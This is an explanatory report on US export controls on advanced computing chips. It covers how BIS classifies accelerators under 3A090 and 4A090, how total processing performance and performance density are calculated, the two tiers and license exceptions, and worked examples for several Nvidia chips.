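# US export controls on advanced computing chips: which accelerators and networking products they cover

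## What US chip export controls are and how a product is sorted

US export controls on advanced computing chips are federal rules that require companies to get a government license before sending certain high-performance chips, or computers that contain them, to certain countries and buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls, which date from October 2022. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a much larger set of rules on commercial and dual-use goods that BIS issues under several export laws, according to its *Part 730*.

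BIS defines the controlled chips by numerical performance limits, which apply to any chip regardless of its designer or name. Because the rules don't list banned models, someone has to measure a product's performance, find its place on the control list, and then determine whether a particular sale needs a license.

### The hardware in question

Training a large AI model means splitting one calculation across thousands of chips and keeping them synchronized. Accelerators do the arithmetic, performing many simple operations in parallel. Most are graphics processors from companies such as Nvidia and AMD. Others are custom chips that a company designs for its own use or for a narrow class of work, such as Google's TPU.

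An accelerator sits idle if data reaches it too slowly, so its designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor in the same package. HBM is a stack of memory dies with a very wide connection to the processor. A server holds several accelerators and a network card that exchanges data with other machines. Switches connect these machines. Each switch contains a chip that receives data on many ports and forwards it to the right destination. Some switch chips link the accelerators within a single rack so tightly that software can treat them almost as one device.

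Most companies that design these chips don't own a factory. A foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan, fabricates the silicon. A packager then cuts the finished wafer into dies, mounts them along with any HBM, and tests the result. Independent packagers are called OSATs (outsourced assembly and test companies), though some foundries also package chips. Much of this work happens in Asia, so US chip rules would have limited reach if they applied only to goods leaving the United States.

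### Why BIS imposed the controls

When it issued the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence. BIS said China was also using them for calculations in the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited China's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, its progress on exascale supercomputers, which carry out a billion billion operations a second, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens with AI tools.

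The same processors also do a great deal of ordinary commercial work. Export law can forbid particular uses, but a seller must then know what the buyer intends. BIS thought that unrealistic in China's case. In the same rule's discussion of chip manufacturing, it argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it harder to tell which items serve restricted ends. A limit on performance avoids this problem, but it also restricts civilian buyers. BIS seems to have been not entirely certain what the controls should cover, since it asked the public whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted.

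The emphasis has moved since then. In the preamble to its latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security worries mainly about the models that a foreign company could train or run on the chips, and how those models could help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

### The control list and its codes

The Commerce Control List sorts products into entries, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 738* explains how to read an ECCN. The first digit gives one of ten categories, including 3 for electronics, 4 for computers and 5 for telecommunications and information security. The letter gives the kind of item: A for equipment, assemblies and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, meaning technical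 know-how. The last three digits distinguish the entries and give some indication of the reason for control.

The entry for advanced computing chips is 3A090. Paragraph a covers the upper tier of chips, b the lower tier, and c high-bandwidth memory. Computers, assemblies and components that contain such chips are covered by 4A090. Last three digits from 000 to 099 normally mark a national security control, but BIS placed both entries under "regional stability" instead. The 9 in the middle is more informative, because BIS uses digits in that position to set apart controls that the United States adopted alone, and it described the 2022 chip control as unilateral.

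Many products were already classified elsewhere on the list before 3A090 existed. A server might fall under 4A003, and a device with strong encryption under 5A002. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) kept such products in their existing entries and added paragraphs ending in .z for those that meet the 3A090 or 4A090 limits or contain chips that do. A 5A002 device that contains a controlled accelerator is therefore classified as 5A002.z.

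That change introduced a mistake that shows how the reason for control affects which countries require a license. Computers in 4A003 had needed a license for nearly every country except Canada, on national security grounds. The 2023 text controlled the .z versions only for regional stability, which covered far fewer countries. Putting a more powerful chip in a computer could therefore make it easier to export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) restored the missing controls the following April.

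Exporters classify their own products. They may ask BIS for a ruling but don't have to, and misclassifying a product is no defense if the shipment needed a license. Anything under BIS's jurisdiction that fits no entry falls into a residual class, EAR99, which covers most ordinary goods.

### What "subject to the EAR" means

The list applies only to products under US jurisdiction, which the EAR calls "subject to the EAR". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* sets out which products qualify. Everything physically in the United States does, and so does every item of US origin, wherever it is. A foreign-made product qualifies if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value, which is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a few embargoed countries. For some products, any amount is enough. A foreign-made product can also qualify because US technology,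 software or equipment was used to make it, even if it contains no American parts. This is the foreign direct product rule, and it matters most for chips made in Asian foundries.

"Subject to the EAR" means that BIS has authority over an item, not that the item needs a license. Even a box of pencils in Ohio is subject to the EAR. Other parts of the regulations determine what, if anything, BIS requires for an item.

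BIS regulates exports, reexports and transfers (in-country). An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, so sending a chip from Taiwan to Germany can count as a reexport even if the chip was never in the United States. A transfer (in-country) is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. Stopovers don't change the destination, so shipping a chip through Dubai to Shenzhen is an export or reexport to China.

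Transfers are easy to overlook because the hardware may not move. Suppose a data center in Malaysia stops renting its racks to a local bank and rents them to a Chinese AI company. Under the November 2026 rule, that change of use can itself require a license if the amount of computing is large enough (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

### The order of questions

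For example, a California company might design an accelerator that a Taiwanese foundry fabricates and a Malaysian firm packages. The buyer is a cloud company in Frankfurt whose parent is headquartered in Beijing. The chip will ship from Malaysia to Germany.

The first step in sorting a chip is to check whether it is on the list, by calculating its figures and comparing them with the limits in 3A090. The main figure is total processing performance, roughly the chip's peak arithmetic rate multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The result also depends on die size and on whether the maker designed or markets the chip for data centers. A chip that doesn't meet the 3A090 criteria may still belong in a lower entry with much lighter controls.

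The chip was made abroad, so the next step is to establish whether US law reaches it. *Part 732*, a guide to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), puts jurisdiction before classification. This order makes sense because a company whose product is outside the EAR has no obligations under it. For advanced chips, it is more practical to classify first. According to a summary by Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, BIS's foreign direct product rule for advanced computing applies only to products that meet the limits of 3A090 or 4A090. One therefore has to know the chip's class before one can tell whether the rule covers it. This example assumes that it does.

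The details of the sale matter only at this stage, when BIS looks at the destination, the recipient and the end use. Shipping this chip to Germany would not by itself require a license, but this sale does because the recipient's parent is in Beijing. The requirement applies to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. If the parent were in Munich, the end use could still trigger a requirement, for instance if the seller knew that the Frankfurt data center would supply a large volume of computing to a Chinese customer. Under the definition that Berkeley Lab reproduces, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it from a person's willful avoidance of the facts.

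Restrictions on end use and end users also apply to products that have no entry on the Commerce Control List. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that need a license for goods others can buy without one, so a chip well under every 3A090 limit may still require a license for a particular buyer.

If the sale needs a license, a license exception may remove the need to apply for one. The April 2024 corrections, for example, split an existing exception for certain less sensitive chips into two. One requires the seller to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and wait up to 25 days for an answer, and the other requires no notice. If no exception fits, the company applies, and its chances depend heavily on whether BIS starts from a presumption of denial or weighs each application case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*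 (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Those chips stayed on the list and still needed a license, but sellers' chances of getting one changed. Press reports that call a chip "banned" or "allowed" tend to omit this distinction.

### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued nearly all of these changes as interim final rules, which take effect while the agency is still collecting public comments. Among them, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the list. A month later, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the license requirement for chips to the whole world and added a control on the weights (learned numbers) of some AI models. *Implementation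 of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) followed one day later and dealt with foundries and packagers.

| Published | Federal Register citation | Main effect on the chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| October 13, 2022 | 87 FR 62186 | Created 3A090 and 4A090, with a license requirement for China |
| October 25, 2023 | 88 FR 73458 | Divided 3A090 into an upper and a lower tier; added the .z paragraphs |
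| April 4, 2024 | 89 FR 23876 | Corrected the 2023 text; restored older controls on .z products; split a license exception in two |
| December 5, 2024 | 89 FR 96790 | Added HBM as 3A090.c; added foreign direct product rules for chip-making equipment |
| January 15, 2025 | 90 FR 4544 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide license requirement and a control on model weights |
| January 16, 2025 | 90 FR 5298 | Made foundries and packagers presume that certain advanced chips belong in 3A090.a |
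| January 15, 2026 | 91 FR 1684 | Case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau |
| November 19, 2026 | Document 2026-23529 | License requirement for data centers that supply much computing to Chinese companies, and for five more countries; AI Diffusion Rule rescinded |

The Bureau of Industry and Security made smaller amendments between these dates. It corrected the license table for 3A090 in February 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) and postponed a deadline in the foundry rule in April 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

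The AI Diffusion Rule is the one most likely to mislead readers, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but left it on the books for another eighteen months. In August 2026, the official text of Part 734 still contained a foreign direct product rule for model weights. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear in the meantime which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule remained valid. The November 2026 rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights, but kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

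Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the newest rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Following an executive order, the rule replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI". In the control list's table of abbreviations, SI already stood for "Significant Items", an unrelated reason for control.

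## Total processing performance: how the main threshold is calculated

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the formula for total processing performance (TPP), the main figure used to sort a chip, in a technical note to 3A090:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

A chip with a TPP of 4800 or more falls in the upper tier, 3A090.a, regardless of its size or intended users. If the TPP is between 1600 and 4800, the chip's classification also depends on how much processing performance it has for its size and whether it is a data center product. A chip with a TPP under 1600 is in neither processor tier.

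Export controls have long used limits on theoretical speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced one measure, millions of theoretical operations per second, with another, weighted teraflops. The newer measure is still used in the older computer entry, 4A003, but it suits AI chips badly. It counts only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long, while AI models mostly use much shorter ones. It also adds up the performance of all the chips in a computer, whereas BIS wanted 3A090 to limit individual chips.

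The October 2022 version of 3A090 already used the figure 4800, but applied it to "bits x TOPS", where TOPS means trillions of operations per second. Companies soon asked what counted as an operation, because the rule didn't define the term and the industry had no consistent definition. One commenter pointed out that a technical note mentioning "bit-manipulation operations" could cover any kind of data processing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) conceded that the calculation was ambiguous and worked with its technical advisory committee on information systems to rewrite it as TPP, which counts only one kind of operation.

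### The terms of the formula

That operation is the multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *A Guide to AI TOPS and NPU Performance Metrics* puts it at the core of AI workloads, because a neural network spends most of its time multiplying inputs by learned weights and summing the results. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 5 and 4, a chip does two multiply-accumulates, first 2 × 5 + 0 = 10 and then 3 × 4 + 10 = 22. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates, in trillions, that a chip can do per second.

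BIS included the 2 in the formula to match datasheets, which usually count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Some chipmakers count them as one, so a trillion multiply-accumulates per second can appear as either 1 or 2 TOPS, according to Cadence, a maker of chip design software. An exporter can usually multiply the datasheet's TOPS or FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) figure by the bit length without doubling it, because the figure already includes the 2.

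Texas Instruments (2023), for example, describes a processor for vision systems whose matrix unit does 1,024 multiply-accumulates on 8-bit numbers in each clock cycle. At a billion cycles a second, that comes to 1.024 MacTOPS, or about 2 TOPS. Multiplying 2 TOPS by 8 bits gives a TPP of roughly 16, and the threshold is nearly 300 times that.

The formula includes bit length because a chip can do more multiplications per second when the numbers are shorter. Cadence gives the example of a chip that moves from 16-bit to 2-bit arithmetic and is advertised as eight times faster, though one 16-bit multiplication is "not the same thing at all" as eight 2-bit ones. The TPP formula cancels out this gain by multiplying speed by bit length. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits scores 600 × 8 = 4800, and one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits scores 300 × 16 = 4800. BIS uses this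 pair as an example of two chips that just reach the limit. Their speeds in MacTOPS are 300 and 150.

BIS sets the bit length by the longest input to the multiplication, so multiplying a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit input gives a bit length of 16. The length of the running total doesn't count. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the total in 32 bits for accuracy, and using that length instead would double their scores.

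Most accelerators work in several formats. The exporter calculates a TPP for each and compares the highest with the limits, since otherwise a manufacturer could choose the format with the lowest TPP. The rate must also be the theoretical maximum, which BIS assumes to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure (the 2025 text says "annual", presumably a misprint for "manual"). Understating the rate in a brochure shouldn't help a manufacturer much, because the same note requires the theoretical maximum.

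Many recent accelerators can skip multiplications by zero if the zeros in a model's weights follow a fixed pattern, typically two in every four. Makers then quote double the speed, "with sparsity". For chips that offer both modes, BIS uses the dense figure, which is the speed without skipping. The note gives no reason, but presumably it is that the sparse figure includes multiplications the chip never performs, and only a model pruned to fit the pattern gets the benefit.

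### What counts as one chip

The formula adds up the performance of all the processing units on an integrated circuit. Suppose a laptop chip has a neural processor that does 50 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 400, and a graphics unit that does 20 trillion at 16 bits, for a TPP of 320. The chip's TPP is then 720.

It is less clear whether to count units that makers don't normally add together. An Nvidia A100 has matrix units, which produce its headline speed, and general-purpose cores, which can also multiply and add, at up to 78 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Taken literally, "all processing units" would include the general-purpose cores and add 1,248 to the score. But the note also refers to the highest value that the manufacturer claims for the chip, which is the figure for the matrix units alone, and people who quote a TPP for the A100 generally use that.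 The A100 is over the limit either way, but counting the extra cores could push a chip that scores 4,500 without them over the limit.

3A090 covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units". The entry doesn't define that phrase, but a note gives examples of the chips it includes: graphics processors, tensor processing units, neural processors, in-memory processors, vision processors, text processors, co-processors and accelerators, adaptive processors, field-programmable logic devices and application-specific integrated circuits. The last two categories are broad. A field-programmable device is a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after purchase, and an application-specific circuit is designed for a particular job, as most custom AI chips are. Ordinary central processors aren't listed, but since the list only gives examples, one with enough matrix arithmetic would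 presumably count too.

The meaning of "digital" is less clear. It seems to exclude chips that multiply with analog currents, but the list includes in-memory processors, some of which work that way.

A commenter on the 2022 rule objected that a field-programmable chip cannot calculate anything until someone configures it, and asked for a practical manual. BIS and its advisers considered writing one but decided that a simpler formula would serve better. Exporters can at least start from the maximum performance the manufacturer claims.

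Large accelerators increasingly consist of several dies in one package. The notes don't cover these directly, but related BIS material points to counting the package as one chip. BIS refers exporters to a note elsewhere on the list for examples of integrated circuits, and that part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* already named "multichip integrated circuits" in its 2001 edition. The bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) tells exporters to calculate performance density using the combined area of all the advanced logic dies in a package, including stacked ones, which would make little sense if the performance figure covered only one die. On that reading, a package of four dies that score 1,500 each has a TPP of 6,000 and is in the upper tier.

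If the same four dies are in four separate packages on one circuit board, their scores are not added together. Entry 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain at least one chip that meets the limit on its own. A server with eight chips that each score 1,500 has no chip in 3A090, even though their combined score would be 12,000.

### Four Nvidia chips

The A100, from 2020, is a good place to begin because its score can be built up from the hardware. It has 108 processor blocks, each of which can do 1,024 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, at up to 1.41 billion cycles per second:

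- 108 × 1,024 × 1.41 billion = about 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, or 156 MacTOPS
- 2 × 156 = 312 trillion operations per second, the figure on Nvidia's datasheet
- 312 × 16 bits = 4,992

At 8 bits the datasheet gives 624 trillion operations per second, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992. The A100 also has a format called TF32, which rounds 32-bit numbers to 19 bits before multiplying them. It runs at 156 trillion operations per second, which yields 4,992 if the length is taken as 32 bits and 2,964 if it is taken as 19, so it can't raise the score. The A100 exceeds the threshold of 4,800 by 4 percent. BIS doesn't explain in its notes why the threshold is 4,800, but it looks very much as if someone chose it with this chip in mind.

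The main risk in calculating the H100's TPP is using the sparse rate instead of the dense one. Nvidia's datasheet for the SXM version, the fastest, lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, with a footnote that this is with sparsity. The dense rate is half that, 1,979 trillion, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit rate gives the same result, and the datasheet lists no 4-bit rate. Using the sparse rate would give 31,664. This wouldn't change the H100's classification, because the chip is already far over the limit, but the same mistake would make a chip with a true score of 2,500 appear to be in the upper tier. Scores can also differ between versions of a product. The H100 sold as a plug-in card is slower and scores about 12,100.

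The Blackwell generation added fast 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia publishes figures for its GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell graphics processors, and dividing by 72 gives the rate for each one. Each processor consists of two dies joined in one package, so they share one score. The processor performs 5,000 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits and 10,000 trillion at 4 bits, and both rates give a TPP of 40,000. The 4-bit format doubles the advertised speed but doesn't raise the score, as the formula's designers intended.

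The next version, Blackwell Ultra, scores higher because of its 4-bit rate. Each processor in the GB300 NVL72 rack has the same 8-bit rate as before, 5,000 trillion operations per second, but Nvidia raised the dense 4-bit rate to 15,000 trillion. The 4-bit calculation gives 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, against 40,000 at 8 bits, and the higher result counts. Thus, 4-bit arithmetic raises the score only when a chip runs more than twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8.

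| Chip | 16-bit rate | 8-bit rate | 4-bit rate | TPP | Multiple of 4800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 624 | 1,248 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| H100 (SXM) | 989.5 | 1,979 | not listed | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| Blackwell (GB200 NVL72) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 8.3 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300 NVL72) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 | 12.5 |

*Rates are dense, in trillions of operations per second.*

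Blackwell Ultra is also an exception to the rule that a chip's dense rate is half its sparse rate. Its 4-bit rate with sparsity is 20,000 trillion operations per second, only a third more than its dense rate. Halving the sparse rate would give a TPP of 40,000, a third below the true score.

These differences matter even for chips far above 4800, because BIS now uses TPP to measure whole data centers. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule's license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies starts above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 758 H100s, 300 Blackwell processors or 200 Blackwell Ultras. The 200 Ultras count the same as the 300 ordinary Blackwells, but a Chinese customer that trains its models in 8-bit or 16-bit formats would get a third less computing from the Ultras.

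### Is peak arithmetic a good measure?

In 2023, BIS justified TPP mostly on grounds of consistency. It wanted objective criteria that different companies would apply in the same way, and the old notes had allowed several ways to calculate the figure. A peak rate suits this purpose because it is a property of the chip, appears on the datasheet, and is known before anyone signs a contract. A reseller can work out TPP without help from the designer. But BIS expected that some sellers wouldn't know a chip's performance density, and offered to ask the designer on their behalf.

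A measure of real speed would be much harder to administer. How fast a chip trains a model depends on the model, the software and the other machines in the cluster, and a seller may know none of these. A buyer could also make the chip train faster after delivery by rewriting the code.

TPP also makes technical sense as a measure because training a large model is mostly matrix multiplication, and a chip's peak arithmetic rate limits how fast it can do dense multiplication. Software may use only part of that peak, so TPP is more dependable for ruling out chips with low peaks than for ranking those above the threshold.

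Chips run well below their theoretical peak. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on H100s, it reported reaching 38 to 43 percent of their peak 16-bit rate. This matters for a threshold because the shortfall varies with the quality of the software and the network. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, almost a third higher than that of Nvidia's H200, but it wouldn't necessarily train a given model a third faster, or faster at all.

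The more serious objection is that TPP ignores memory, which matters far more than arithmetic for some work. An arithmetic unit can only work on numbers that have reached it, so designers put a lot of effort into keeping it busy. Texas Instruments says it designed even its small vision chip so that the matrix unit would always have values to compute.

When a chip runs a language model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, to write an answer for a single user, it has to read all 70 gigabytes of weights from memory and do about 140 billion operations for each token (roughly a word). At its peak, an H100 could do those operations in 0.07 milliseconds. Reading the weights at 3.35 terabytes per second takes about 21 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. An H200 has the same TPP but reads memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, which cuts that time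 to about 15 milliseconds and makes it over 40 percent faster at this task.

This example is extreme. Companies that run models usually serve many users at once, so each reading of the weights is shared among them, and training reuses each number many times. In both cases arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again. TPP is therefore a better measure for limiting training, which was BIS's main purpose in 2022 and 2023, than for limiting the use of finished models.

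BIS has since begun to consider memory bandwidth. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) rule, chips bound for China get case-by-case review if they fall within both a TPP limit of 21,000 and a limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second on total DRAM bandwidth, the speed of the connection between a chip and its main memory. BIS named the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The bandwidth limit affects only license review, so a processor with very fast memory and modest arithmetic performance can still stay off the list.

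Critics of TPP can also cite BIS's 2023 admission that chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. But the 2022 control failed at least partly because of its second condition, which concerned how fast a chip exchanged data with others. A maker could escape the control by slowing that connection without reducing the chip's processing performance, so the admission is weaker evidence against TPP than it seems.

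The TPP limit of 4800 applies to each chip separately, and BIS recognized that a buyer could get around it by purchasing a larger number of smaller data center chips that together were just as powerful. Lowering the limit would have caught many of those chips, but also graphics cards for games and other consumer products with similar scores. BIS instead added a test that divides TPP by the area of the silicon.

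## Performance density and the data center question

Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its applicable die area, which is the area in square millimeters of the silicon that counts under the rule. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a die of 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.4.

Dividing a chip into smaller ones doesn't change its performance density. Suppose Nvidia sold the H100 as four separately packaged chips, each with a quarter of the arithmetic units and a quarter of the area. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is under 4800, and a buyer could wire them together and recover most of an H100's performance. But each chip would still have a density of 19.4, so a density limit would still apply.

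The density limit applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. If Nvidia cut the H100 into ten pieces, each would have a TPP of 1,583 and fall below that threshold, though the buyer would have to pay for a separate package, memory and network connection for each piece. BIS gave no reason for the threshold, but without one the density limit would probably cover many small, efficient chips that nobody would use to train a large model.

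### Which silicon counts

BIS counts the whole area of every logic die made with a process that uses non-planar transistors. In a planar transistor, the gate that switches the current lies on top of a flat channel. In a non-planar one, the channel rises from the surface and the gate wraps around three or four of its sides, which controls the current better in very small transistors. Most foundries switched to non-planar transistors at the generation they call 16 or 14 nanometers, so nearly all recent processors qualify.

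Because only non-planar dies count toward the area, adding silicon to lower a chip's density is expensive. Otherwise, a designer could halve the calculated density by adding a large, cheap die from an old production line. The memory dies in an HBM stack don't count either, and neither does a passive interposer, the sheet of silicon wiring that connects a processor to its memory. It is less clear whether the die at the bottom of each HBM stack counts. It contains logic, and some memory makers have moved it to a non-planar process for HBM4. A literal reading of the definition would include it, and fitting newer memory would then lower a chip's density.

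If a die counts toward the area, all of it counts, including cache and the circuits that communicate with other chips. AMD's MI325X has eight compute dies of about 115 square millimeters each, stacked on four dies of about 370 square millimeters each that hold cache and connections. The total is roughly 2,400 square millimeters, which gives a density of 8.7. The compute dies alone would give about 23. A designer can therefore lower a chip's density by adding cache, which also speeds up some kinds of work.

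### The two tiers

The Bureau of Industry and Security set these limits in October 2023. A chip meets the limits of the upper tier, 3A090.a, if it has either:

- a TPP of 4800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

It meets the limits of the lower tier, 3A090.b, if it has either:

- a TPP of 2400 or more but less than 4800, and a density of 1.6 or more but less than 5.92, or
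- a TPP of 1600 or more, and a density of 3.2 or more but less than 5.92.

For a data center chip, the result looks like this:

| Performance density | TPP under 1600 | TPP 1600 to under 2400 | TPP 2400 to under 4800 | TPP 4800 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.6 | neither | neither | neither | 3A090.a |
| 1.6 to under 3.2 | neither | neither | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 3.2 to under 5.92 | neither | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
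| 5.92 or more | neither | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

The definitions overlap in two places. A chip with a TPP of 3000 and a density of 4 meets both tests for the lower tier, which makes no difference. Read literally, the definitions also put a chip with a TPP of 6000 and a density of 4 in both tiers, because the last test for the lower tier has no upper limit on TPP. The table puts that chip in the upper tier because BIS denied its license exception for less sensitive chips to any data center chip "meeting the parameters of 3A090.a", so the seller would gain nothing from classifying it as lower-tier too.

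BIS described the upper tier as the most powerful data center chips. Its lower tier covers chips that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. BIS didn't explain why it set the performance density threshold at 5.92. The A100's TPP is just over the 4800 threshold, and its die area of 826 square millimeters gives it a performance density of 6.04, also just over the threshold.

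### What a larger die costs

Nvidia's L4 is a small data center card for running trained models and processing video. Its datasheet lists 485 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, so the dense rate is 242.5 trillion and the TPP is 1,940. That is about an eighth of the H100's TPP and far below the 4,800 threshold. But the L4's die measures 295 square millimeters, which gives it a performance density of 6.6 and puts it in the upper tier with the H100.

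The L40, a bigger card of the same generation, has a TPP of 2,896 on a die of 609 square millimeters. Its density is 4.8, so it falls in the lower, less restrictive tier even though it is the more powerful card.

Nvidia's L20, a chip made for the Chinese market, shows how a maker can use a large die to stay under the density limit. It has the L40's die with part of it switched off, and does 239 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, almost exactly the L4's speed. Its TPP is 1,912 and its density is 3.14. A data center chip with a TPP below 2,400 is outside both tiers if its density is under 3.2, so the L20 is not on the list. At a TPP of 1,912, staying under 3.2 requires a die larger than 597.5 square millimeters, and the L20's die exceeds that by about 11 square millimeters.

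The L20 needs more silicon than the L4. A standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 200 dies of the L4's size but only about 90 of the L20's. Large dies are also more likely to contain a defect. With one defect per ten square centimeters, a plausible figure for a mature process, about 150 of the small dies and 48 of the large ones would have no defects. Nvidia can reduce this loss by using flawed dies in the L20, provided the flaws are in the parts it switches off. But any good die it uses in an L20 is one it can't sell in an L40, which is 1.5 times as fast.

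Lithography machines can normally expose at most 858 square millimeters at a time, which limits how far a maker can lower density by enlarging a single die. The fastest single-die data center chip that stays off the list therefore has a TPP just under 2,400 and a die of at least 750 square millimeters. Nvidia's H20, also made for China, comes very close, with a TPP of 2,368 and a die of 814 square millimeters. At a TPP of 2,400, the density has to be below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimeters, or two dies of nearly the maximum size. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 needs about 3,000 square millimeters, or four such dies. The density test makes each unit of computing power more expensive, but it doesn't prevent a determined buyer from getting it.

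### Chips for other uses

Performance density matters only for chips designed or marketed for data centers. Under Note 2 to 3A090, the entry doesn't cover a chip that is "not designed or marketed" for data centers and has a TPP under 4800.

The note's main effect is to exempt consumer applications, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes the change that way. But the note doesn't mention consumers, so a chip for a car or an engineer's workstation can also qualify.

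Without the exclusion, the upper tier would include mid-range gaming cards such as the RTX 4070. That card uses the same die design as the L4, with fewer processor blocks switched on. Nvidia advertises 466 trillion operations per second with sparsity, which gives the card a TPP of 1,864 and a density of 6.3. BIS wrote that it added the note so that the wider limits would not "increasingly control certain non-datacenter ICs" over time.

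The exclusion applies only to chips with a TPP below 4,800, and the RTX 4090 exceeds that limit. Nvidia advertises 1,321 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. The rate without sparsity is half that, 660.5 trillion, which gives a TPP of 5,284, so 3A090.a covers the card however Nvidia markets it. In December 2023 Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090 D for China, with 114 active processor blocks instead of 128. Its advertised rate of 1,177 trillion gives a TPP of 4,708, which is 11 percent lower than the RTX 4090's and about 2 percent under the limit.

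| Card | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 1,940 | 295 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| L40 | 2,896 | 609 | 4.8 | 3A090.b |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | under both tiers |
| RTX 4070 | 1,864 | 295 | 6.3 | outside 3A090 by the exclusion |
| RTX 4090 | 5,284 | 609 | 8.7 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,708 | 609 | 7.7 | outside 3A090 by the exclusion |

The 4090 D has well over twice the L20's TPP. If Nvidia sold it for data centers, its performance density would put it in the upper tier.

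Nvidia lowered the TPP of its next generation in a different way. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of 6,704. For the 5090 D, Nvidia kept the same number of general-purpose cores but cut AI arithmetic throughput by 29 percent, which reduced the TPP to 4,750. Most of a game's work runs on the general-purpose cores, so players lose little performance.

A controlled card also affects the classification of the computer that contains it. One company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to exempt civilian products that contain a single 3A090 chip, unless someone had put the chip there to evade the rules. BIS refused because it wanted to stop people from avoiding the chip control by putting the chips inside other products. Exporters therefore need to take the same care with a gaming PC that contains an RTX 4090 as with the card itself.

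### License exceptions for less sensitive chips

A chip covered by 3A090 may still qualify for a license exception. In October 2023 BIS created the Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) exception. It covered lower-tier data center chips, such as the L40, and chips for other uses with a TPP of 4800 or more, such as the RTX 4090, although the heading in the rule mentions only "Consumer-Grade ICs". Upper-tier data center chips were ineligible, including the L4, which is smaller than the L40.

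To use NAC for a sale to China, the seller needs a written purchase order, except for commercial samples, and must notify BIS before the first shipment under that order. If BIS and the other reviewing agencies don't object within the 25 days, the seller gets a confirmation number to enter in the export filing. If they object, the seller can't use the exception. In practice, this is closer to a quick license application than to an exemption. NAC is also unavailable for military buyers and uses, and it doesn't lift the license requirements for companies on the Entity List.

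That may explain why Nvidia made the 4090 D. Each order for the original card would depend on a review that could end in approval or denial, whereas a card under 4800 needs no review under 3A090.

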